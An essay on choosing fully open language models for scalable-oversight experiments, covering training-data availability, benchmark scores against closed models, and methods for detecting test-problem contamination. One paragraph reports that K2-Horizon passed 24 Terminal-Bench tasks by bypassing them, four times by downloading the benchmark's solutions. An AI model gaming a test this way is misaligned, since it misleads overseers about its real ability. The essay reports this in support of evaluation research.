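Pythia's training data, the Pile, was easy to download when EleutherAI released the models, but the complete version is now hard to get lawfully. Quartz's *The pipeline that fed creative work into AI systems* describes the Pile as an 886-gigabyte collection of English text that EleutherAI assembled in 2020. Its Books3 component contained roughly 191,000 copyrighted titles from a pirate website. A Danish anti-piracy group forced Books3 offline in July 2023, though copies had already spread. *Massively More Training Text*, a news item about a newer book collection, says Books3 is no longer lawfully available.

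The site that hosted the Pile took down the whole collection. Monology, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, then posted a copy without the components most likely to infringe copyright, including the two book collections, according to *No longer downloadable (and solution!)*. The University of Washington's computing service has a similar copy for its own researchers, according to Hyak's *The Pile*. The web pages that remain in both copies surely include copyrighted text as well.

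A researcher can therefore still search most of the text Pythia was trained on. A math problem found in the reduced copy was in the training data, but one that isn't found there may still have been in one of the missing books. EleutherAI has since published a successor dataset built from openly licensed text, described in *The Common Pile v0.1*. It is useful for training new models, but not for checking whether a problem was in Pythia's training data.

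Pythia's base models can't have been trained on GSM8K, so there is no need to search their training data for it. That data, the Pile, dates from 2020, and GSM8K's problems were written specially for the test in 2021. However, Pythia is too weak at mathematics for this to be of much use. MATH also appeared in 2021, but many of its competition problems were already online, so the Pile may contain them even though it can't contain the dataset.

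### Fully open models on contest mathematics

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, so guessing gives about 25%. According to Ai2, the largest Pythia model scores around chance. A debate judged by such a model would reveal very little, because the model couldn't follow either side. The smallest Olmicro model scores well above chance on multiple-choice questions with 275 million parameters, less than a fortieth as many as the largest Pythia. It also solves some math and coding problems. Ai2 reports that further training can substantially improve the smallest models' mathematics at little cost.

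The largest improvement came between OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct scored 49.2% on MATH and 4.6% on AIME 2024, while Olmo 3.1 Think, which is the same size, scored 96.2% and 80.6%. Ai2 trained the Think model to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The base model is much weaker, and Olmo 3 Base 32B scores only 80.5% on GSM8K, a much easier benchmark. An experimenter who wants a subject model for contest problems therefore needs the post-trained version, and has to search the post-training data for contamination too.

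On these tests, models of this size with open training data now do at least as well as those without it. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 96.2% on MATH and 78.1% on AIME 2025, against 95.4% and 70.9% for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 32B. K2-V2, the fully open 70-billion-parameter predecessor of K2-Horizon, scored 94.5% and 70.3%. All of these models came out after the 2025 exam, so the exam's date alone doesn't rule out that its problems were in their training data.

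The K2-Horizon models score close to the maximum on AIME 2026. After post-training, the version with 3.7 billion parameters scores 90.8% and the 7-billion version 90.2%. The largest model scored 92.5% at the end of midtraining. AIME scores therefore barely distinguish a 3.7-billion-parameter model from one a hundred times its size. Because the scores are so high, the AIME has also become a poor source of problems for experiments in which the subject model should sometimes be wrong.

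The AIME can still separate an overseer from a strong subject model if the overseer is weak enough. At the end of midtraining, the smallest K2-Horizon model, with 0.9 billion parameters, scored 12.3% on AIME 2026 and 53.1% on GSM8K, while the 32-billion-parameter model scored 92.2% and 95.8%. A gap as wide as the one on AIME within one family would suit weak-to-strong training.

The 7-billion and 32-billion models were trained on the same batches of text at every step of pretraining, as were the 3.7-billion model and the 36-billion mixture of experts. The Qwen models in earlier experiments lack this property. If a test problem leaked into the pretraining text, both models in a pair were trained on it equally often and at the same points. An experimenter could then study how size affects memorisation, knowing that neither model had been trained on more copies of the problem. These pairs are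 less useful as overseer and subject because the two models are so close in ability. The 7-billion model scored 87.6% on AIME 2026 at the end of midtraining, less than five points behind the 32-billion one.

### How far behind the closed models are they?

The gap is wider on harder tests. The K2 Team compared its largest model with the Luna and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The results below are percentages. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has expert-level questions in many fields, and CritPt has research-level physics problems. Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking test work with tools, the first through tasks on a computer's command line and the second through simulated customer service at a bank.

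| Test | K2-Horizon 375B | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 87.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| HLE, without tools | 32.0 | 39.5 | 38.5 | 41.3 |
| CritPt | 8.6 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 16.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.2 | 80.9 | 75.7 | 80.5 |
| τ³-Banking | 34.0 | 31.1 | 28.7 | 37.3 |

The K2 Team names expert-level scientific reasoning as the model's main weakness. It solves about half as many CritPt problems as Claude Sonnet 5, and well under half as many as either version of GPT-5.6. It beats both GPT-5.6 versions on the banking tasks, so using it would sacrifice much less capability in an experiment on supervising office work than in one on research-level science.

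K2-Horizon's Terminal-Bench score needs correcting from 70.2% to 66.9%. The K2 Team had another model review the 500 attempts that passed, and it flagged 24 in which K2-Horizon had bypassed the task instead of solving it. In four of these, K2-Horizon had downloaded the benchmark's solutions from the internet. The corrected score counts all 24 as failures. Searching the training data would not have revealed this cheating, because it happened during the test. In an oversight experiment on math problems, a subject model with web access could cheat in the same way, even if its training data is uncontaminated.

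A second comparison includes stronger closed models than these. It uses MathErrataBench, a test that the K2 Team built, in which a model reads a mathematics preprint and lists its errors, with the location and severity of each. The team chose 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, and collected 717 known errors, most of them from corrections that the authors made in later versions. In one example, a theorem claims that a method's error shrinks with the fourth power of the step size, but the formula gives only the third power.

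Finding errors in someone else's proof is closer to an overseer's job than solving contest problems is, and K2-Horizon's largest model is much worse at it than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the known errors in a set of papers, including 45 of the 47 most serious. K2-Horizon's largest model found 35.7%, including 26 of those 47. GPT-6 Astra found every known error in 46% of the papers, and K2-Horizon's model did so in 12%.

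Part of that lead may come from the scoring. A judge model checks which of the known errors appear in each list, and false alarms don't lower the score, so a model that reports more will tend to score higher. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 errors per paper, while the others reported between 2 and 7. The K2 Team hadn't trained its model for this task and expects that doing so would narrow the gap.

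Still, the result helps to show how much of the loss in ability comes from requiring open training data. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, found 51.5% of the errors, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 53.8%. An experimenter who only needs to download the weights loses about 26 percentage points compared with GPT-6 Astra, and one who also wants to search the training text loses another 16. Some of those 16 points probably reflect size, since GLM-5.3 has about twice as many parameters as K2-Horizon's largest model.

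The best closed models now solve almost all of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. The top score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, October 2026). The K2 Team did not test on FrontierMath, so there is no direct comparison, but results on both CritPt and MathErrataBench suggest that the best fully open model would score far lower.

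The gap between fully open models and the best closed models therefore depends on the problems used. Fully open models are already good enough at school and contest mathematics to serve as the subject model, and their main drawback there is that they get too few problems wrong. The best closed models are far ahead in research mathematics, which is closer to what scalable oversight is ultimately for.

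### Will there be more of them?

Non-profits, universities and public institutes built all the fully open models in the table, and they have little to sell to fund the next one. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter Think model at $2.75 million, for 1,024 GPUs over about 56 days. That figure covers the final training process but not the research that led up to it, and larger models cost far more.

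The main worry is whether Ai2 will keep funding large open models. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026 to work on frontier-scale AI. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that "the cost to do extreme-scale open model research is extraordinary", and that the board had to ask whether charitable money was best spent on keeping up. He said work on OLMo would continue.

GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* later reported that Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led the OLMo project, was also leaving Ai2 for Microsoft. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that Ai2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, was replacing its general annual grant with funding for individual proposals. They expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over building open foundation models. A spokesperson for the fund said its strategies were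 still under development and that Ai2's mission was unchanged.

There is also evidence on the other side. Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded, and a separate five-year project to build open models for science has $152 million in backing from the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA. In an interview that Ai2 (2026) published in May, its interim chief executive, Peter Clark, called open models "fundamental to what we do" and said teams were working on the next generation. On 30 November, Ai2 announced a week of four open releases, beginning with Olmicro.

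This suggests that Ai2 will continue to release open models, but it is less clear that they will keep up with frontier models. The largest Olmicro model has 2.7 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for Olmo 3. Olmicro is very well suited to studying how models memorise, but it is not a stronger subject model for experimenters.

For the strongest fully open models, experimenters now depend mainly on the Institute of Foundation Models, which released K2-Horizon about a year after K2-V2. The institute relies on companies that publish data and weights. NVIDIA supplied much of the web text for K2-Horizon, and models from OpenAI, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek generated a large part of the remaining data. If those companies became less open, the next fully open model would be harder to build.

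Data that is public now may also disappear, as most of the Pile's original downloads did. Many people keep copies of a model's weights because they are small enough to store, but few keep the training text. Experimenters who expect to check a model for leaked problems later would benefit from saving its data when they choose the model. K2-Horizon's data, for example, takes up 21.6 terabytes, which fits on a couple of hard drives.

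## Searching a training corpus for copies of a test problem

Search tools cut a math problem into overlapping pieces, called n-grams, each n words or tokens long, and count how many of them appear in the training text. Searching for the whole problem as one string would miss most copies, because a copy on a forum rarely matches the original exactly. Counting n-grams takes little enough computation to run on trillions of words and is good at finding near-verbatim copies, but it can miss a copy that only renames the variables.

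### One problem, step by step

A made-up test problem might read, "Let x and y be positive integers such that x + y = 13 and xy = 36. Find x² + y²." The numbers are 4 and 9, so the answer is 97.

The researcher first puts the problem and the training text into the same form, usually by converting both to lower case and removing punctuation. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an open training dataset, also removed common English words so that the n-grams would consist mostly of content words.

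The researcher next cuts the problem into 8-grams. If everything between two spaces counts as a word, the problem has 22 words and therefore 22 − 8 + 1 = 15 different 8-grams. The first is "let x and y be positive integers such", the next starts one word later, and the last is "and xy = 36 find x² + y²". The researcher then counts how many of the 15 appear in a given training document. The table shows this count for four possible documents, along with the counts for shorter and longer n-grams.

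| Training document contains | 5-grams shared (of 18) | 8-grams shared (of 15) | 13-grams shared (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem, word for word | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| The problem, with "Determine" instead of "Find" | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| "Let x and y be positive integers such that 7 divides x − y. Prove that 7 divides x² − y²." | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| "Let a and b be positive integers such that a + b = 13 and ab = 36. Find a² + b²." | 1 | 0 | 0 |

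The first two documents are true matches. The third is a false alarm, because it shares only the stock opening of a number theory problem. The search misses the fourth, which is the same problem with the same answer, because the variables break up every run of eight words.

Shorter n-grams don't solve this. With 5-grams, the unrelated problem shares five pieces with the original and the renamed copy shares only one ("be positive integers such that"), so any cut-off low enough to flag the copy would also flag the unrelated problem.

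### Choosing n

Thirteen words has been a common match length since GPT-3 in 2020. It removes most false alarms, but a problem with fewer than 13 words, such as "What is the remainder when 2^100 is divided by 7?", has no 13-grams to search for. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture of 13-grams and 7-grams. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of open models for studying memorisation, describes searching for passages of up to 40 tokens in full and, for longer passages, searching for pieces half as long as the passage.

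Short n-grams are a particular problem in mathematics because its language is repetitive. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) measured what share of the 7-grams in held-out documents from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, also appeared in the part used for training. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia articles and 72.8% for a collection of generated math exercises. A new exercise can therefore share most of its 7-grams with the training text without being in it.

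But searches for long n-grams miss copies with small edits. *Concise-9B* (2026) describes a reasoning model whose developers compared their test problems with their training problems several times. For one test set, they had compared only identifiers and whole texts. When they later checked for shared 8-grams and shared openings, they removed another 35 problems from that set and 3 from a set whose competition problems had already passed a 13-gram search. Most of the newly found math problems were MATH test problems that nearly duplicated training problems.

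One solution is to find candidates with short n-grams and then check each one more closely. For *MeditronFO* (2026), a medical model, a training example was flagged if it shared any 8-gram with a test problem. A second step aligned the two texts token by token and removed the example only if they were similar enough throughout. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) describes a related method, borrowed from genetics, that starts from an 8-token match and extends it in both directions, allowing a limited number of mismatches. If someone had changed a single word in the middle of a problem, this method would still match the text on both sides of it as one passage.

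Lists of stock phrases also help avoid false matches. The Phi-4 team compiled common 13-grams that should not count as evidence of copying, including strings of answer options such as "a i only b ii only c iii only". The MixtureVitae team filtered out exam instructions and ignored any 13-gram that appears in both the training and test splits of a benchmark.

### Searching trillions of words

A researcher can index the training text once and then look up any phrase in it, or index the test problems and scan the training text for matches.

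*Infini-gram* (2024) indexes the training text with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the text "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". To count "ana", the computer finds the first and last entries that begin with those letters, which gives two. Because the list is sorted, it can find them by repeated halving, as a person does with a dictionary, and the search time barely grows with the size of the text. *Infini-gram* indexed 5 trillion tokens, including the Pile and Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models. In one corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

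Infini-gram can also search for documents that contain several phrases at once, which is useful for word problems. A search for both "Tina" and "36 sodas" could find a reworded copy of the GSM8K problem about Tina's party that an 8-gram search would miss.

The index is about six times the size of the text, though. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced it to 44% of the text's size with an FM-index, a structure from bioinformatics. The FM-index stores only every 32nd entry of the sorted list, plus a compressed and reordered copy of the text that the computer uses to work out the other entries. Indexing 46 terabytes took 50 days on a single machine. Lookups are slower, taking roughly one to three seconds to count a 100-character string, and searching for several phrases together is impractical. Anyone can search the finished indexes through a website, so checking whether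 a problem is in the Pile doesn't require a copy of the Pile.

Ai2's tool *decon* indexes the test sets instead of the training corpus. Test sets are tiny by comparison, so an index of their n-grams fits in memory. According to Ettinger and colleagues, who used *decon* for Olmo 3, it then reads through each training document as follows.

1. It samples n-grams at regular intervals, skipping the text between them, and looks each one up in the index. Nearly all of them match nothing.
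2. When one matches, it checks the neighbouring n-grams to the left and right. It keeps a list of the test problems that could be the source, and drops a problem from the list after 11 misses. Very common n-grams don't trigger this step on their own.
3. It calculates how much of each remaining test problem it has found, giving more weight to n-grams that are rare among the test problems:

   overlap = weight of the problem's n-grams found in the document / weight of all the problem's n-grams

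4. It combines the overlap for the question with the overlap for the answer, by default in the proportion 0.75 to 0.25. It also adjusts for length, so that short texts have to match more closely.
5. If the score reaches a threshold, the document counts as contaminated.

The weighting in the third step makes stock phrases count for less. Suppose the made-up problem belongs to a test set of 1,000 problems, 50 of which begin "Let x and y be positive integers such that". The usual weight for an n-gram is log(N/d), where N is the number of problems in the test set and d is the number that contain the n-gram. The two stock 8-grams then get a weight of log(1000/50) ≈ 3.0 each, and the other thirteen get log(1000) ≈ 6.9 each. This lowers the overlap of the unrelated problem about divisibility from 2 / 15, or 13%, to 6.0 / 95.8, or 6%.

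For K2-Horizon, the K2 Team used decon with 8-grams and removed documents that scored 0.85 or more. If a page has the copy that begins its last sentence with "Determine" and also gives the answer, the question overlap is about 0.71 and the combined score is 0.75 × 0.71 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.78. The length adjustments wouldn't raise it to 0.85, so the page would stay in the training data because of one changed word. A page that copied the question exactly but gave no answer would also stay, since it could score at most 0.75. These scores assume that the K2 Team kept the default proportions, but the result fits their remark that most of the matches they removed were near-exact copies, with about 172,000 of the 197,000 scoring 0.95 or higher.

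### What searches have found

Developers of open math models have published such searches since at least 2023, when the Llemma team looked for long runs of words that the model's training text shared with the problems in MATH and GSM8K. Training corpora have since become much larger, and the results depend heavily on which text is searched.

The K2 Team found few copies relative to the size of its corpus. Counting each pair of a training document and a test problem as one match, *K2-Horizon* lists 5,218 matches with GSM8K in 966 documents, 1,619 with MATH-500 in 1,462 documents, and none with either 2025 AIME exam. Documents with GSM8K problems contained more than five each on average, which suggests that many were compilations or copied datasets. Documents with a MATH-500 problem usually contained just one. The counts don't show what share of the test problems had leaked, because a few popular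 problems could account for most of the matches.

They also leave out two parts of the corpus, the Arabic text and some instruction-style reasoning data, which together had another 12,616 matches across all the tests. The reasoning data had the highest contamination rate of any source, though only 0.026% of its documents were contaminated.

The K2 Team removed documents it found, so these figures describe the raw data, not what the models trained on. It scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed documents only for the 18 on which it reports results. MATH-500 was one of the 18, but the list does not include the other 4,500 problems in the MATH test set. An experimenter who uses those problems has to run a new search.

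Xu and colleagues measured the share of test problems that had leaked. They cut each question into pieces of 50 characters, about eight or nine words, starting a new piece at every word. They called a problem "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces appear in the corpus and "suspicious" if between 20% and 80% do. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* extends the results to newer releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The table gives the percentage of dirty problems in the Pile; in DCLM-baseline, a large filtered web corpus; and in six monthly crawls.

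| Text searched | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile (2020) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| DCLM-baseline (2022) | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Crawl of January 2025 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 10.0 |
| Crawl of February 2025 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| Crawl of March 2025 | 6.9 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Crawl of April 2025 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 40.0 |
| Crawl of May 2025 | 74.2 | 0.8 | 40.0 |
| Crawl of June 2025 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 13.3 |

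The dirty share of GSM8K rose from under 1% in the April crawl to 74% in the May crawl. Each crawl covers a different selection of pages, and a single page that lists a whole test set can make most of it dirty. Xu and colleagues traced most of the GSM8K matches in the January crawl to one dataset on Hugging Face. Its creators had deliberately put errors into the solutions, so it didn't contain the correct answers. The AIME problem they traced came from a website that publishes the exams with solutions. A developer who trains on several crawls gets the test problems leaked in all of them, unless filtering removes the pages.

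Small differences between these rates mean little, because Xu and colleagues give the GSM8K rate for the January crawl as 5.5% in one place and as 76 problems out of 1,000 (7.6%) in another.

The Pile and DCLM-baseline are too old to contain the 2024 AIME, so they also provide a test for false alarms. Of the 30 AIME problems, 2 were suspicious in the Pile and 4 in DCLM-baseline. Stock phrasing or similar older problems probably explain this, especially because the matching pieces can come from different documents. No AIME problem was dirty in either corpus, so the 80% threshold seems to work well here. A language model that reviewed the dirty matches from all the benchmarks classed only 1% to 3% as false positives. In the January crawl, 58% of the dirty matches included the answer in its original form, while 30% had the question but no answer.

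### Olmo 3's pretraining text

Ai2 ran decon only on the later stages of Olmo 3's training data, starting with midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues justify this with earlier findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. The search found all of GSM8K and complete test or validation sets from other benchmarks that existing instruction datasets had copied into templates. Ai2 removed matches with the benchmarks it uses for evaluation.

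The pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens didn't go through this process, so an experimenter who wants to use Olmo 3 has to search it. For problems outside Ai2's evaluation suite, the experimenter also has to search the midtraining data.

Searching a whole training corpus for copies of a test problem is manageable. In the worked example in its documentation, Ai2's program Decon took 176 seconds to check 30 gigabytes of web text and found 7,699 matches in 1,851 documents. At about four characters per token, Olmo 3's pretraining mix is some 24 terabytes, or 800 times as much. At the same speed, searching it would take about 40 hours, plus the time to download the data. By default, Decon looks for only three benchmarks, including GSM8K, so the experimenter would have to add MATH and AIME.

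### Guessing from the model's behaviour

When the training text is private, researchers can only look for signs of it in the model's behavior. They usually use *membership inference*, which tries to tell from a model's output whether a particular text was in its training data. The basic idea is that training on a text should lower the model's *loss* on it, which is high when the model gives the actual words a low probability.

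Some texts are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen them, so most methods adjust the loss. Duan and colleagues tested five methods. One uses the raw loss, and three compare it with another model's loss, how well the text compresses, or the loss on slightly altered copies. The fifth uses only the least likely words.

The study used Pythia because its training data is known. For each model, it tested how well each method could tell texts in the Pile's training set from texts in its held-out test set. It measured this by AUC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen training text as more likely to have been trained on than a randomly chosen held-out text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. On math exercises, the AUC was between 0.465 and 0.523 across six model sizes and all five methods, so the methods did about as well as guessing. Only computer code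 had an AUC above 0.6.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. Models train on vast amounts of text and usually see each document about once, so each one has little effect on the model. Held-out text also shares so many phrases with training text that the two are hard to tell apart. The methods worked better on models that had trained on the same data several times, so they may be more useful for a problem that appeared many times than for one that appeared once.

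Some earlier studies reported much better results, but Duan and colleagues argue that the held-out texts in those studies were newer than the training texts. A method could then succeed by detecting differences between older and newer writing. In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), several methods applied to a Pythia model had AUCs between 0.59 and 0.68 on one set of math texts, but a "blind" baseline that does not use the model scored 0.67. Nearly all of the methods' apparent success could have come from differences between the training and held-out texts.

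Stronger methods take a lot of compute. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) trained many reference models with up to a billion parameters each. They showed that membership inference can work on pretrained models, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An experimenter who used such a method to drop test problems would discard many clean ones and keep many that had leaked. Work on better ways to evaluate these methods continues, for example in *CheckMIABench* (2026) and *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

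Other tests assess a whole benchmark instead of single texts. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) used one called CoDeC to check the math problems in its experiments. CoDeC puts other problems from the same benchmark before a problem and measures whether the model then assigns that problem a higher or lower probability. Examples normally help a model predict what follows, so CoDeC counts a problem as memorised if they make the prediction worse.

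The score is hard to interpret without knowing what a clean model would get, so Senatorov and colleagues used Pythia-1.4B as a baseline, reasoning that its training data is older than both GSM8K and MATH. The table gives the percentage of problems that CoDeC flagged.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 34.9 | 51.2 |
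| Falcon3-3B-Instruct | 78.1 | 70.8 |

This is a good use of a fully open model, and the differences are large enough to make some exposure to GSM8K very plausible. On MATH, CoDeC flagged about 15% of the problems for Pythia, but the infini-gram mini search found copies of only 0.6% of MATH-500 in the Pile, so many of the flags are probably false alarms. The Pile may contain versions of MATH problems that an exact search misses, but it would take a lot of them to explain the gap. Senatorov and colleagues conclude that much of the MATH test set can be solved by recall, which seems stronger than this evidence supports. Pythia is also far weaker at mathematics than the other models, and that alone could make extra examples affect it differently.

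Tests based on likelihood also depend on exact wording. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, examined one such test on Qwen2.5-Math. Paraphrasing the problems lowered the contamination score from 0.42 to 0.06 for GSM8K and from 0.73 to 0.19 for MATH. Their alternative makes the model answer without writing out any reasoning, and compares its results on the original problems with those on versions with new numbers. A model that does much better on the originals has probably memorised answers. This method can catch paraphrased copies without access to the training text, but it judges the benchmark as a whole, so an oversight experimenter can't use it to decide which problems to drop.

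### When a search finds nothing

A careful search with no hits shows that the text searched contains no near-verbatim copy of the problem, which none of the behavioural tests can establish. The model may still have trained on the problem. The copy may use other notation, as in the example with a and b, or it may be a paraphrase or a translation, which the K2 Team says its own search would not find. It may also be in text that nobody can search. For example, K2-Horizon's clean result for the 2025 AIME does not cover the unpublished midtraining data.

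Suppose that 10% of the problems in a test set leaked in some form, a search finds 60% of the leaked ones, and the experimenter drops every problem with a hit. Of the original set, 4% leaked without being found and 90% never leaked, so the leaked share falls from 10% to 4 / 94, or about 4.3%. If the search found 95% of the leaked problems, the share would fall to about 0.6%.

An experimenter can estimate the search's detection rate by adding altered copies of some test problems to a sample of the training text and counting how many the search finds. The alterations should include changes that people make in practice, such as new variable names and different ways of typing formulas.

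Zero hits can mean that the search is broken rather than that the corpus is clean, so it is also worth searching for text known to be there. For instance, GSM8K problems should turn up in OLMo 2's reinforcement learning data. The first version of Ai2's decontamination process failed to remove copies of SQuAD v2, a reading test, because of an error in how it prepared the text.

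## Paraphrased, translated and look-alike problems

Finding the reworded and translated copies that string search misses requires searching by meaning, which takes more compute and depends on a judgement about when two problems are the same.

### One problem, five variants

This section reuses the made-up problem from the worked search: "Let x and y be positive integers such that x + y = 13 and xy = 36. Find x² + y²." The answer is 97. The table lists five related texts that a training corpus might contain, with the n-grams each shares with the original.

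| Variant | Text | Answer | 8-grams shared (of 15) | 13-grams shared (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | "Two positive whole numbers add up to 13 and have a product of 36. What is the sum of their squares?" | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Translated | "Seien x und y positive ganze Zahlen mit x + y = 13 und xy = 36. Bestimme x² + y²." | 97 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra step | "Two positive whole numbers have sum 13 and product 36. Square both, add the squares, and give the sum of the digits of the result." | 16 | 0 | 0 |
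| New numbers | "Let x and y be positive integers such that x + y = 15 and xy = 44. Find x² + y²." | 137 | 6 | 1 |
| New story | "A rectangle has a perimeter of 34 cm and an area of 60 cm². How long is its diagonal?" | 13 cm | 0 | 0 |

The reworded and translated variants clearly count as contamination, because a model could learn the answer from them. The variant with an extra step counts if it comes with a worked solution, because 97 appears in the solution as a step towards 16.

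The variant with new numbers teaches the method, x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy, but not the answer. A model that memorised 137 and repeated it would get the test problem wrong. The rectangle problem teaches the same method, because the rectangle's squared diagonal is the sum of its squared sides. I would call these practice problems, since a model that has trained on them still has to work out the answer to the test problem.

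String search can remove the wrong variants. *MathForm* (2026), which presents a model that translates mathematics into the proof language Lean, removes any training example that shares a 13-gram with a test item. That rule would delete the variant with new numbers and keep the three that lead to 97.

Practice problems matter less than leaked answers in an oversight experiment, because a judge or student that has learned the method still has to apply it. But a model trained on hundreds of variants of each test problem may be much better at the test than at other mathematics, so a result on that test may not hold elsewhere.

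### Searching by meaning

The usual method turns each text into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a model produces so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The searcher compares two embeddings a and b by their cosine similarity,

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. A translation can score high without sharing a single word. But so can two different problems on the same topic, so a language model or a person then has to read the closest pairs and decide which are duplicates.

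*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a method between the two kinds of search. The program represents single words as vectors and finds phrases whose words are each close to the corresponding word of the query, allowing for some added or omitted words. It builds each phrase one word at a time and drops any beginning that never occurs in the corpus, which keeps the number of candidates manageable. It searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and found contamination that exact search had missed.

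This would probably catch the copy with a and b in place of x and y, which the 8-gram search missed. It would do less well on the reworded variant, because the program relies on the words being in roughly the same order. The index for those 1.4 trillion tokens also takes up 21.6 terabytes, even after compression.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the largest search of this kind on a fully open model. They embedded a 1% sample of Olmo 3's base training data, drawn so that each source kept its share, and all the data that Ai2 used to turn the base model into the Instruct version. They then compared these texts with four tests, none of which is a standard math test:

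- MBPP has short Python tasks for beginners.
- CodeForces has contest programming problems.
- MuSR has murder mysteries with two suspects each.
- ZebraLogic has grid puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house and so on.

For MBPP and CodeForces, Gemini 3 Flash labelled a sample of the closest pairs, and the team trained smaller models on those labels to judge the rest. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 77.5% of CodeForces problems (later revised to 75.9%). Harder CodeForces problems were about as likely to have a duplicate as easier ones. Ai2's filter would have removed only 5.83% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces and 0.10% for MBPP.

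The CodeForces figure depends on how many matches are counted for each problem. Counting only the closest match gives 28.4%, while counting the closest 100 gives the headline figure. Spiesberger and colleagues reasonably treat the headline figure as a lower bound, because they searched so little of the pretraining text.

The result also depends on what counts as a duplicate. The judge's instructions covered both restatements of the test problem and training problems that would supply an important part of the solution. The team later sorted the pairs by type.

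| How the training text relates to the test problem | CodeForces (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3 | 2.2 |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9 | 19.3 |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| Translation into another human language | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Opposite question, same logic | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| More general problem that includes the test problem | 8.0 | 22.6 |
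| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2 | 42.9 |

The pairs in the first four rows are the same problem in another form, and they make up about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. Those in the largest group resemble the earlier rectangle example. In one MBPP pair, the test problem is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the problem in the training text is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. A programmer who knows the second can solve the first by counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, but has to notice that this works.

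So the share of CodeForces problems that had leaked as true restatements, the kind of leak that matters most for oversight experiments, must be lower than three quarters. The counts of pairs don't give that share.

The judge, however, probably undercounts duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 23 CodeForces pairs of each type by hand and had the judge assess each pair ten times. It never labelled an unrelated pair as a duplicate, but it failed to label about 30% of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem as duplicates.

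ZebraLogic is a simpler case because its duplicates were exact. At least 49.5% of its 1,000 puzzles were in Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning data, along with their solutions. For grids of four by four or larger, the share was at least 70%. The model's score on the test rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think training on the puzzles is the likely reason. The Olmo team has since fixed the problem. The search found no duplicates for MuSR.

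### Training on the duplicates

To find out whether such texts affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Instruct further on duplicates of half of a test's problems, then tested it on both halves. The duplicates were new versions made for the experiment, such as a murder mystery retold from the same facts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on the half whose duplicates the model trained on and then on the other half.

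| Training data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training (whole test) | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 |
| Similar texts from Olmo 3's own data (whole test) | 65.3–68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

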